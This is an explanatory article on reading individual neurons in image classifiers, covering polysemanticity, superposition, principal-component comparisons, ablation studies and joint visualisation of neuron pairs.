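*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found blends of this kind in two late layers, fc6 and fc7, whose neurons each take input from the entire image. For some neurons, the optimisation produced the same hybrid from every starting point, such as a yellow dog and a bathtub. Clean neurons may be even less common outside vision, as Elhage and colleagues wrote that they seemed rare in large language models.

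A network can produce polysemantic neurons even when it can tell apart the things they respond to. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1. One neuron in layer 4c detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

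Olah and colleagues proposed that a network can save neurons by using the same ones for several features, which they called superposition. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, a few neurons can carry both signals, and a later layer can still recover each one.

### Three features in two neurons

A small example with invented numbers shows how superposition works. Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three features, each with its own direction:

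- fur: (1, 0)
- wheels: (0, 1)
- water: (0.7, 0.7)

When several features are present, their vectors add up, each multiplied by its strength.

Suppose that strengths run from 0 to 1 and that each photograph contains at most one of the three features. Neuron 1's top photographs will all show fur, because fur can raise the neuron to 1 and water only to 0.7. Neuron 2's will all show wheels. Each neuron seems to have a single clear meaning, and water appears in neither set, although the layer represents it. Water can be identified only by both neurons being active at once.

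The next layer can detect water with a neuron that computes ReLU(0.7h₁ + 0.7h₂ − 0.7). Its output is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 for fur alone or wheels alone, and 0.98 − 0.7 = 0.28 for water. But if fur and wheels are both present at full strength, the output is 0.7, more than water alone can produce.

If fur and wheels each have a strength of 0.7, the activation vector is (0.7, 0.7), the same as for water. The network can't distinguish these cases from the two values, so it can only rely on one being much more common than the other.

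If each feature is present in 1 per cent of images, independently of the others, water appears without fur or wheels in about 0.98 per cent of images, and fur and wheels appear together without water in about 0.01 per cent. The first case is 99 times as likely as the second, even before we consider the strengths of the features. If each feature is present in half of all images, each case occurs in one image out of eight, and the vector does not reliably distinguish between them. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs.

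Elhage and colleagues observed this dependence by training tiny networks to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it represented all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

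Fitting more features than neurons into a layer causes interference, because one feature's presence looks like a slight presence of others. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still uses the earlier paper's measure of interference, the dot product of the two features' directions. For fur and water this is 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.7, which is severe. A layer with hundreds of neurons has far more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

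Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in small networks trained on artificial data, but they called it "very unclear" how far this carries over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition either, as the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. A layer with two neurons and only two features could represent the features as (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Both neurons would respond to both features, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. To establish superposition, researchers also need evidence that the layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* infers this for language models partly from how many things they have learned about, noting that GPT-3 has probably learned about more people than it has neurons (5 million).

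### Describing one neuron more fully

Researchers have responded to complicated neurons by describing each one in more detail. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* grouped the photographs that excite a neuron, averaged the images in each group and started a separate optimisation from each average. The added term with which *Feature Visualization* pushed its optimised images to differ works another way. To compare two images, it takes the values *h* that they produce in a layer and, for each pair of neurons *i* and *j*, adds up the products over all positions *p*:

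Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ hᵢ(p) hⱼ(p)

This gives one table of numbers per image, and the added term penalises images with similar tables. For a neuron in layer 5a that responds to balls, the method produced several kinds of ball. But the term can also introduce details unrelated to the neuron, such as stray eyes, and it may not separate footballs from tennis balls as a person would.

The table *G* does record which neurons are active at the same positions, but the method uses this only to make the images differ from one another. A viewer still gets a set of pictures of one neuron.

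Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the single label of *Network Dissection* with a logical formula. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. For each neuron, their program started with the concepts that scored best alone, then added others with AND, OR or NOT, keeping the ten best formulas at each step. *Network Dissection* would label unit 106 "bullring". Their formula for it included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, and raised the IoU from 0.05 to 0.17.

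Formulas with up to ten concepts raised the average IoU across the layer from 0.059 to 0.099. Longer formulas tend to score higher anyway, so part of the gain may just reflect their flexibility, and even 0.099 leaves most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. Using the formulas, Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated ones. One neuron detected vertical rails, but the dataset had no label for these, so its formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

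These formulas cover only the highest 0.5 per cent of a neuron's values. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided each neuron's non-zero values into several ranges, fitted a formula to each, and found that the formula could change with the range. In the example with three features, this method could reveal water, which appears among neuron 1's moderate values but never among its highest.

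Even this fuller description covers only one neuron. The AND in a formula joins two concepts in an image, such as water and the absence of blue, not the activity of two neurons. If every neuron had a perfect formula, someone could use the concept labels to work out which neurons are active on the same images, but not whether the next layer adds their activations, treats them as a sign of some third thing, or treats them as redundant. With an average IoU of about 0.1, the actual formulas can't even reliably show which neurons are active together.

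### Faults in the pictures are a separate problem

Some criticisms of feature visualization concern how well a picture describes its own neuron. These criticisms matter to anyone who uses the pictures, but fixing the faults would not add the missing information about other neurons.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much people learn from the pictures. They showed participants images that strongly and weakly excite a neuron in InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. With optimised images, the ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. With real photographs, they were right 92 per cent of the time, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster on average.

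A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants saw only one example image, as is common in publications, accuracy fell to 65 per cent with an optimised image and 73 per cent with a photograph. Accuracy was only slightly higher for neurons that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret than for randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant.

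These results favour reading neurons, since people could predict something about most of them. But the task was deliberately easy. One of the two new photographs was among those that activated the neuron most and the other among those that activated it least, so participants never had to judge a moderate activation.

Geirhos and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether to trust the pictures. Besides testing ordinary networks, they showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that the pictures change completely while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same. They recommended using the pictures to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as photographs.

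### Layers with no special axes

Many recent image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and keep a vector of numbers for each patch. Each stage of the network computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream. Some stages, called MLP layers, compute the update by passing each vector through a hidden layer of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

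Elhage and colleagues argue that the residual stream of a transformer, like a word embedding space, has no privileged basis, but that the neurons of its MLP layers are special axes. They base this on the architecture of transformers in general, not on measurements of vision models. If the argument holds for vision transformers, it makes sense to ask what neuron 37 in an MLP layer detects. There is no similar reason to single out the 37th number in the residual stream, so someone studying that space needs another way to choose directions.

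MLP neurons can be hard to read even though the layer has special axes, because superposition can still keep features from lining up with those axes. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, wherever there are more features than dimensions. The clean curve neurons of InceptionV1 are therefore weak evidence that a vision transformer's neurons are readable, even in layers where it makes sense to read neurons.

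### Signs that a neuron may be read alone

The easiest check is to compare a neuron's optimised image with photographs from across its whole range of activation values. If the photographs that activate it moderately show weaker versions of what is in those that activate it strongly, as they did for neuron 379, a single description may be enough. If they show something else, the neuron probably represents part of another feature.

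A description should also predict how the neuron responds to images made to test that description. For a curve detector, these could be drawings of curves and of near misses such as angles. Estimating how much of the neuron's total output the description covers also helps, because a neuron can respond to one feature at its highest activations and to other things most of the time. The weights that feed into the neuron can also help show whether something else activates it.

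Anyone testing a published claim should use the same network the claim was made about. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one normalisation step, and that this significantly changed the model's behaviour.

If a neuron passes all these checks, we know what makes it respond, but its value can still be ambiguous. Neuron 379 takes a moderate value both for a flat curve at its preferred orientation and for a well-formed curve turned slightly away from that orientation. In the second case, the neighbouring curve neuron also starts to respond, so identifying the curve requires reading both neurons.

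## Measuring what a neuron-by-neuron account leaves out of a layer

Neuron 379 and its nearest neighbours in the curve family often respond to the same curve, so their values tend to rise together. A researcher can use a sample of a layer's activations to measure how much neurons' values rise together across the whole layer. Removing neurons then shows how much the network's accuracy depends on each one individually, and how much of a neuron's effect comes from photographs like those in its top set.

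### Variance along neurons and along components

The measurement starts with a large set of activation vectors. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and kept one vector from a random position in each. Always using the centre would have favoured whatever tends to appear in the middle of photographs.

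The next step is to subtract each neuron's average value and calculate the covariance Cᵢⱼ of every pair of neurons, which is the average product of their deviations. Variance measures how widely values spread around their average. Along a direction *v* of length 1, it is

Var(v) = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢ vⱼ Cᵢⱼ

The variance along a neuron's axis has only one term, the neuron's own variance. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to the first, and so on, until there are as many components as neurons. The components' variances add up to the same total as the neurons' variances, so it makes sense to compare the top few components' share of that total with the top few neurons' share.

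Take an invented layer of 100 neurons, each with a variance of 1, in which every pair has a correlation of 0.3. The total variance is 100, so each neuron holds 1 per cent. The first component gives every neuron the same weight, 1/10, and its variance is

0.01 × (100 × 1 + 9,900 × 0.3) = 30.7

One direction therefore holds 30.7 per cent of the layer's variance, although no two neurons are strongly correlated. The other 99 components hold 0.7 per cent each. If the neurons were uncorrelated, each component would hold 1 per cent, and counting by components would have no advantage over counting by neurons.

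The comparison also depends on the chosen variance threshold. Reaching 80 per cent of the variance in this layer takes 72 components or 80 neurons, a small difference. With a correlation of 0.9, the first component alone would reach that threshold.

*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for AlexNet. Its clearest example is fc1, the first of the late layers in which every neuron takes input from the whole image. The first 42 components hold 80 per cent of the layer's variance, but it takes the 2,782 most variable of its 4,096 neurons to hold the same share.

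The first 42 principal components always hold at least as much variance as any 42 single neurons, because no set of 42 perpendicular directions can hold more. Only the size of the gap is therefore informative. Here the gap is large, a factor of 66, which means that much of the activity in fc1 consists of large groups of neurons rising and falling together.

Matching the information in 42 components does not necessarily require reading 2,782 neurons. That count includes only each neuron's own variance, but a neuron's value also helps predict the values of the neurons it correlates with. In the invented layer, the best straight-line prediction from one neuron accounts for 0.3² = 9 per cent of the variance of each of the other 99. Knowing one neuron's value therefore accounts for (1 + 99 × 0.09)/100, or 9.9 per cent of the layer's variance, about ten times the 1 per cent included in the count.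 If a layer contained 50 exact copies of a wheel neuron, either a single component or any one of the copies could stand in for all of them.

A small gap can also be misleading. For the three on/off neurons described earlier, each principal component accounts for a third of the variance, as does each neuron. Principal components depend only on pairwise covariances, so they don't capture the restriction on all three neurons together.

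A component also may not correspond to anything the layer represents. Dey and colleagues (2020) built 28 artificial stripe detectors that differed in the spacing of the stripes, their angle, and the position of the light and dark bands. Principal components recovered the spacing and position but missed the angle, even when the researchers used six components. Independent component analysis, which doesn't force its directions to be perpendicular, recovered all three properties. In InceptionV1's first layer, 16 principal components missed two of the seven properties the researchers expected to find.

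They judged these by eye from pictures, while looking for properties they already had in mind, and they acknowledged the risk of confirmation bias. But that bias would make a method look better at recovering those properties, so the misses are probably real.

### Reading a component as a row of pictures

In the 2025 study, Dey and colleagues also tested how well people could make sense of components compared with neurons. They represented each component or neuron by a row of pictures for points along its direction, from one end to the other. Each of 22 participants saw the same row twice, once in the right order and once shuffled, and had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. In every layer of AlexNet, participants did better on average with components than with neurons. The differences were largest in the second convolutional layer and in fc1 and fc2.

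Putting the pictures in order is quite different from understanding a direction, though. People could easily order a row that went steadily from dark to light without knowing what the component contributed to recognising a dog. Values along a high-variance component are also more spread out. In the invented layer, the standard deviation is about 5.5 along the first component and 1 along a neuron's axis, so the pictures at the two ends of the component's row are more likely to look different.

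Borowski and colleagues set a different task, and people did well on it with single neurons. A neuron may therefore have a recognisable peak without changing smoothly as it approaches that peak.

Dey and colleagues concluded that explanations of networks like AlexNet should use a basis such as principal components instead of neurons. Their evidence supports using components to get an overview of a layer, but it is weaker as a case against reading individual neurons at all. They compared components with neurons only in AlexNet, although they also published pictures of components for two ResNets and a vision transformer.

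### Removing directions from a layer

A direction can have a large variance and still matter little, because the next layer may give it almost no weight. Ablation tests this by removing the direction and measuring how much worse the network performs. To remove a neuron, one usually sets its value to zero. To remove a direction *v* of length 1, one subtracts the part of the activation vector that lies along it:

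h′ = h − (h · v)v

Suppose *h* is (3, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). Then h · v = 2.6, and removing the component of *h* along *v* gives h′ = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08). If the layer has already applied rectification, no photograph could have produced that negative value. Some of the damage from an ablation can therefore come from giving the next layer an input unlike any it received in training.

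Dey and colleagues cumulatively removed mixtures of neurons, called components, from AlexNet, starting with the highest-variance component, and measured ImageNet accuracy as they went. They then did the same with individual neurons. In most layers, removing components reduced accuracy more than removing neurons. If the network's decisions depended on separate neurons, removing the most important ones ought to reduce accuracy at least as much as removing the same number of components.

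Unlike the variance comparison, this test doesn't favour components by definition. But it still gives them an advantage, because it removes equal numbers of components and neurons. Removing 42 components from fc1 takes out 80 per cent of the variance, and removing 42 neurons takes out far less, so it's unsurprising that removing the components reduces accuracy more. Removing equal amounts of variance and comparing the loss of accuracy would be more informative.

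The result also depends on the value that replaces a neuron's output. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fixing neurons at their average value hurt performance significantly more than fixing them at zero. One possible reason is that many rectified neurons output zero most of the time, so zero is more typical for them than their average.

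### Whether selective neurons matter more

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether the neurons that look most meaningful are also the ones a network depends on. They scored each neuron's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on photographs of buses and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. One that responds only to buses scores 1.

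Researchers removed neurons one at a time from networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and measured the damage to performance. If the networks relied mainly on class detectors, removing the most selective neurons would have done the most damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so selective neurons tended to matter less, though nearly all of that relationship came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective neurons was no more harmful than removing others.

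Networks that depended heavily on a few neurons also tended to do worse on new images. When Morcos and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that the network could only memorise the images, accuracy fell faster as they removed neurons than it did in networks trained on correct labels. They also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. The five that did best on new images withstood the loss of neurons better than the five that did worst.

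Later work by Facebook AI went beyond removing neurons and changed how selective they became during training. *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* reports that discouraging class selectivity in a ResNet18 raised its test accuracy by over 2 per cent, so a network evidently doesn't need neurons that each favour one class.

Morcos and colleagues suggested that searching for a neuron's ideal input, as feature visualization does, may be misleading. Their experiments don't fully support this suggestion, because, as they acknowledged, they measured selectivity only for classes and the results might not carry over to features. A neuron that detects wheels, for example, responds to buses, bicycles and tractors, so its class selectivity is low even though the feature it detects is easy to name.

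### A neuron that matters for bedrooms

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that averaging over all classes hides what a single neuron does. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

In the Places version of AlexNet, neuron 115 of conv5 responds to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent. With 365 classes of equal size, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the overall figure by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

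For more than half of the neurons in conv5, removing the neuron lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes will turn up some large drops by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, obtained with a rotation like the one in *Network Dissection*. The worst drops were larger for neurons than for random directions.

Network Dissection scores, which measure what a neuron detects, also helped predict which class would be hit hardest by removing it. A simple classifier using these scores picked the right class for 39 per cent of neurons in networks it had not trained on, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a random guess among 365 classes. This is good evidence that labels for single neurons can give some information about their function.

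The two studies are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues said. Overall accuracy barely depends on any one neuron, but the accuracy of a particular class can depend on one a good deal. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found some units important for most classes, some for specific classes, and some for none. These class-specific effects also weaken the ablation result from AlexNet, because Dey and colleagues measured overall accuracy, where damage to a few classes is hardest to notice.

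A class tends to rely on a small group of neurons rather than a single one, and some neurons in the group may compensate for the loss of others. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons from conv5 one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. For individual classes, it was very low after 10 to 15 removals. Removing random neurons had a negligible effect.

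How much a class relies on one neuron also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout, which switched off a random half of the conv5 channels at each training step. The retrained network was 2 per cent less accurate, but removing a single conv5 neuron lowered the accuracy of the worst-affected class by much less than before. The layer also had far fewer interpretable neurons, as measured by Network Dissection.

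### The effect of ordinary activations

A neuron's picture and its top photographs describe its highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect occurs there. They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, set one neuron at a time to zero, and recorded the change on each of 50,000 photographs. For neuron *k* and image *x*, they defined the impact as

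Iₖ(x) = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

ΔAcc is the accuracy the neuron adds on that image, as a share of the network's total accuracy. ΔL is the corresponding change in the loss, a penalty for giving the correct class a low probability, as a share of the total loss. The impact is positive if the neuron helps. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation, averaged over positions, and added up the absolute values of the impacts from the top down. Dividing by the sum for all images gives the share of the neuron's total effect that comes from the top images.

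| Images counted, from the highest activation down | Share of images | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, layer 4 | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

If a neuron's top photographs were enough to explain its role, the upper rows would be close to 100 per cent. If every image mattered equally, the share of the effect would match the share of images, as it nearly does in the first layer. Across the network, each of the top 100 photographs matters 7.6 times as much as an average one, but the other 49,900 together account for most of the effect.

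The figures may exaggerate how much information a neuron carries about ordinary images. Suppose a neuron has a value near 0.4 on almost every photograph. Setting it to zero removes a steady contribution that later layers have adjusted to, so predictions shift on thousands of images that the neuron doesn't distinguish. Ignoring the signs of the changes has a similar effect, since tiny improvements and tiny losses add up instead of cancelling. Replacing each neuron's value with its average instead of zero would divide the effect differently and might give a smaller share to middling values.

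Some individual neurons also clearly respond to different things at ordinary activations than at their highest ones. Neuron 136 in layer 4 of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower values to dogs and similar animals, which someone looking only at its top photographs would miss.

### Predicting a neuron on every image

Oikarinen and Weng tried to describe a neuron across its whole range of activations with a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. To test a description, they used SigLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image, to estimate how likely each concept was to be present in each of 10,000 photographs. The weighted sum of those estimates gave a predicted activation for each photograph, which they compared with the neuron's real activation.

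For the neurons in layer 4 of ResNet-50, predictions from Network Dissection's labels had an average correlation of 0.12 with the real activations, while the best weighted sums reached 0.38. A correlation of 0.38 leaves about 86 per cent of a neuron's variance unexplained. For neurons in the last MLP layer of two vision transformers, the weighted sums reached 0.35 and 0.22.

A stricter test replaced the neuron's real values in the network with the predicted ones and measured how much the loss changed. A perfect prediction would score 1, and always using the neuron's average would score 0. The best descriptions averaged 0.073. If a short description of each neuron could replace it, both kinds of score would be near 1. Oikarinen and Weng believed that much of the difficulty came from the neurons themselves, which may have no short description, but poor descriptions or errors by SigLIP could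 also lower the scores.

A later study asked people to judge the images. Earlier human evaluations had mostly shown raters the photographs that activated a neuron most and asked whether a description fitted them. This test is too lenient, because "animal" would pass for a neuron that responds only to huskies. Automatic scores can be lenient too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) found that many common scores did not change even after massive changes to the concept labels.

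In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead had raters mark which images contained the described concept, and used the answers to estimate how well the concept's presence correlated with the neuron's activation across all images. The best methods reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Descriptions written by language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because the models worked from the images that activated the neuron most and described them too specifically.

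Rater error may explain some of the shortfall. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), put the error rate at about 13 per cent. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images and one person rates each image, that rate gives about 44 correct marks and 6,500 false ones, which would make the correlation very low even for a perfect description. The researchers reduced the problem by using several raters per image and allowing for how rare most concepts are, but could not remove it.

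## Visualising two neurons together

The simplest way to look at a combination of neurons is to make one image for two of them. Olah and colleagues did this in *Feature Visualization*, using the same optimisation that produces images of single neurons.

### Adding two neurons

The program maximises the sum of the two neurons' values:

x* = arg max [a₁(x) + a₂(x)]

The gradient of the sum is the sum of the two gradients, so if changing a pixel raises one neuron's value and lowers the other's, the program makes that change only when the gain is larger than the loss. In activation space, the program maximises along a direction that weights the two neurons equally, 45 degrees from each of their axes.

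Olah and colleagues described this as arithmetic on neurons, by analogy with word embeddings, where adding and subtracting word vectors can produce the vector of a related word. For example, they combined a "black and white" neuron with a "mosaic" neuron to produce a black-and-white mosaic. The optimisation could instead have filled one part of the image with grey and another with coloured tiles. The two patterns probably merged because one neuron mainly constrains colour and the other mainly layout, so every part of an image can activate both. A wheel neuron and a fur neuron would be harder to combine this way.

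The mosaic is evidence of joint representation, but not that the two neurons activate together on real photographs, since the program built the image and photographs may never activate both. It also doesn't show a non-additive effect, because the calculation leaves out the later layers that use the two neurons' values. Olah and colleagues didn't report how often such sums produced a sensible blend, so we can't infer from a few good examples what to expect from an arbitrary pair.

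### Moving gradually from one neuron to the other

A sum gives one image per pair. To see how one neuron's pattern gives way to the other's, Olah and colleagues made a series of images with changing weights:

(1 − t) a₁(x) + t a₂(x)

The program maximises only neuron 1 at *t* = 0 and only neuron 2 at *t* = 1. With five images, *t* might be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The direction moves from neuron 1's axis to neuron 2's in uneven steps. It is 18 degrees from neuron 1's axis at *t* = 0.25 and 45 degrees at *t* = 0.5.

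By recording both neurons' values for each image, the experimenter can learn more about the pair from the series than from the sum. The table gives the values (h₁, h₂) that a perfect optimisation would reach in three invented cases. The first two are networks A and B from earlier. In the third, the neurons trade off smoothly, with h₁² + h₂² never above 1.

| *t* | Any pair of values | Never both active | Smooth trade-off |
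|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.95, 0.32) |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 0.75 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.32, 0.95) |

If the neurons are compatible, the intermediate images can all look alike. If they exclude each other, the series jumps from one pattern to the other partway through. A gradual change in the values suggests a trade-off between them.

### Keeping the images comparable

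Each optimisation starts from different noise, so an eye that appears at the top left of one image may appear at the bottom right of the next. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), another Distill article, points out that these differences in layout can swamp the smaller differences that come from changing the weights. Its remedy is to build each image from a part of its own and a part that the whole series shares:

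Pᵢ = σ(Uᵢ + S)

Here *Uᵢ* is specific to image *i*, *S* is shared by all the images, and σ maps the result to a valid brightness between 0 and 1. The shared part usually has a lower resolution, so it mostly determines the rough layout, while the details come from *Uᵢ*.

This makes some solutions easier to reach than others, without changing what the program is maximising. The article illustrates this with two numbers, *x* and *y*, each chosen to minimise (z² − 1)². The best values are 1 and −1, so separate searches from random starting points end at different values about half the time. Now let x = u + s and y = v + s, where both searches adjust the shared number *s*. If they start at x = 0.1 and y = −0.4, separate searches would take *x* to 1 and *y* to −1. But the slope at *y* is over three times as steep as the slope at *x*, so *s* falls and pulls *x* below zero, and both end at −1. In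 the same way, a shared layout makes it more likely that two neighbouring images will put the eye in the same place.

Olah and colleagues also added an alignment term, which rewards images in the series for producing similar activations in lower layers. Lucent, a feature visualization library, implements this as a penalty on the distance between neighbouring images' activations at a chosen layer. Its documentation says that sharing part of the image works quite well alone and that the alignment term "may just be obsolete".

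With the alignment term, each image has to resemble its neighbours as well as excite the neurons, so a series can look smoother than the relationship between the two neurons really is. Anyone drawing conclusions from a smooth transition should regenerate the middle images independently and check that the neurons reach similar values.

### Choosing among 130,816 pairs

The mosaic example began with two neurons that the researchers had already recognised. At one minute per picture, visualising every pair of neurons in layer 4c would take 91 days, and visualising every triple would take about 42 years. Someone would then have to look at all the pictures, so researchers need a way to choose which pairs to visualise.

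One option is to look for neurons that are active together more often than chance predicts. Suppose we take 100,000 patches, each from a different photograph, and give each neuron a threshold that it exceeds on 2 per cent of them. If two neurons were unrelated, they would both exceed their thresholds on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the patches, or 0.04 per cent. That is about 40 patches. If they actually coincide on 0.6 per cent, or 600 patches, the ratio is

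0.006 / (0.02 × 0.02) = 15

so they are active together 15 times as often as chance predicts. This doesn't mean that they usually act together. Neuron 2 is active on only 30 per cent of the patches that activate neuron 1, and the correlation between their on/off records is about 0.29.

The ratio is unreliable for neurons that are rarely active. If two neurons were each active on just 10 of the 100,000 patches, the expected number of joint patches would be 0.001, so a single coincidence would give a ratio of 1,000. Layer 4c also has so many pairs that a test with a one-in-a-thousand false positive rate would let through about 131 of them by chance. Using only one patch per photograph avoids counting the same wheel several times in overlapping patches.

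*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) shows how to measure chance matches between neurons directly. It studied a spiking version of ResNet-18, in which each neuron (one channel at one position) either sends a pulse or stays silent at each time step. The researchers showed the network 10,000 small photographs for four steps each, giving every neuron a 40,000-step record. They then shifted the records in time by random amounts, 150 times. Shifting keeps each neuron's own pattern of activity but destroys any real match between two neurons.

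About 7 to 14 per cent of pairs in consecutive layers, depending on the layers, had a positive correlation more than four standard deviations above the shifted average. That is far more than chance would produce, but the correlations were weak. With records this long, an ordinary correlation of a few hundredths would exceed that threshold. The size of the ratio or correlation is therefore a better guide than statistical significance to whether a pair's joint picture is worth making.

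Even strong co-activation may only identify near-duplicates. Two neurons that both respond to wheels will often activate together, and their joint picture will probably show another wheel. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025), a study of the MLP layers in transformers, uses a score that is higher for pairs whose activations are strongly correlated but whose weight vectors are perpendicular. The idea is that such neurons respond to the same inputs but detect complementary features. Pairs that activate together less often than expected by chance can also be informative. If 40 patches would be expected to activate both neurons by chance but none do, the neurons may represent alternatives.

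### Choosing pairs by what they feed into

Another way to choose a pair is to look for two neurons with strong weights into the same neuron in the next layer. Someone who suspects that a car neuron combines wheels and windows would start with the neurons that have the largest positive weights into it. A large weight has little effect if the neuron it comes from is rarely active. Multiplying each weight by that neuron's typical value when active gives a better idea of its contribution than the weight alone.

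*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) automates a more careful version of this for image classifiers. It takes the image patches that most strongly activate a target neuron and estimates how much each neuron in the previous layer contributes to the target's value on those patches. It does this by scaling the earlier neurons' activations up from zero and averaging the slope of the target's response along the way. Removing the highest-scoring neurons should change the target's top patches most, and in the paper's tests the scores correlated strongly with that change.

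Cao and colleagues then group neurons that capture similar visual features. This helps find neurons with similar functions, but it would probably put the black-and-white neuron and the mosaic neuron in different groups, and their sum is interesting because their features differ. A better way to find complementary pairs would be to choose two high-scoring neurons with different top patches before grouping.

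A shared target is a reason to study two neurons as a pair, which co-activation alone is not. But the two neurons may never be active together, and even if they are, the target may simply add their contributions without any interaction between them.

### Scoring every pair in one layer

Researchers can test every pair of neurons if they use existing photographs instead of optimising a new image for each pair. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested all 32,640 pairs of the 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

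They averaged each neuron's activation over all positions in a photograph, then rescaled it so that every neuron had the same mean and spread. For each pair, they added the two rescaled values and found the five photographs with the highest sums. An interpretability index, II, measured how similar those five looked to a separate vision model. They then compared the pair with its better member:

Synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

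For most pairs the synergy was negative, so adding the neurons gave a less coherent set of photographs than the better neuron gave alone, but a good fraction of pairs improved. Klindt and colleagues found the same overall pattern in recordings from macaque visual cortex. Correlated neurons tended to have slightly higher synergy, but some uncorrelated pairs also gave very coherent sets, which a search based only on co-activation would miss.

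The index is a rough guide. A model using the same kind of similarity matched people's choices best in the early layers, where it scored up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Each index also depends on just five photographs, so some of the best scores among 32,640 pairs will be partly due to luck. Neurons that were already coherent gained least from pairing, and Klindt and colleagues took this to mean that pairing dilutes them. Part of this result comes from the formula, which subtracts the better neuron's score and so leaves a coherent neuron less room to improve.

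Even so, most pairs evidently don't form a clear new concept when added, at least in this layer, so a blend as striking as the black-and-white mosaic is probably not typical.

### When a joint picture misleads

One neuron may dominate the sum. Suppose neuron 1 can reach a value of 10 and neuron 2 only 2. An image that produces (10, 0) has a sum of 10, and one that produces (6, 2) has a sum of 8, so the program selects the first image, which looks like the picture for neuron 1 alone. Dividing each value by that neuron's maximum fixes the problem in this example, because the sums become 1 and 1.6. Klindt and colleagues' rescaling serves the same purpose.

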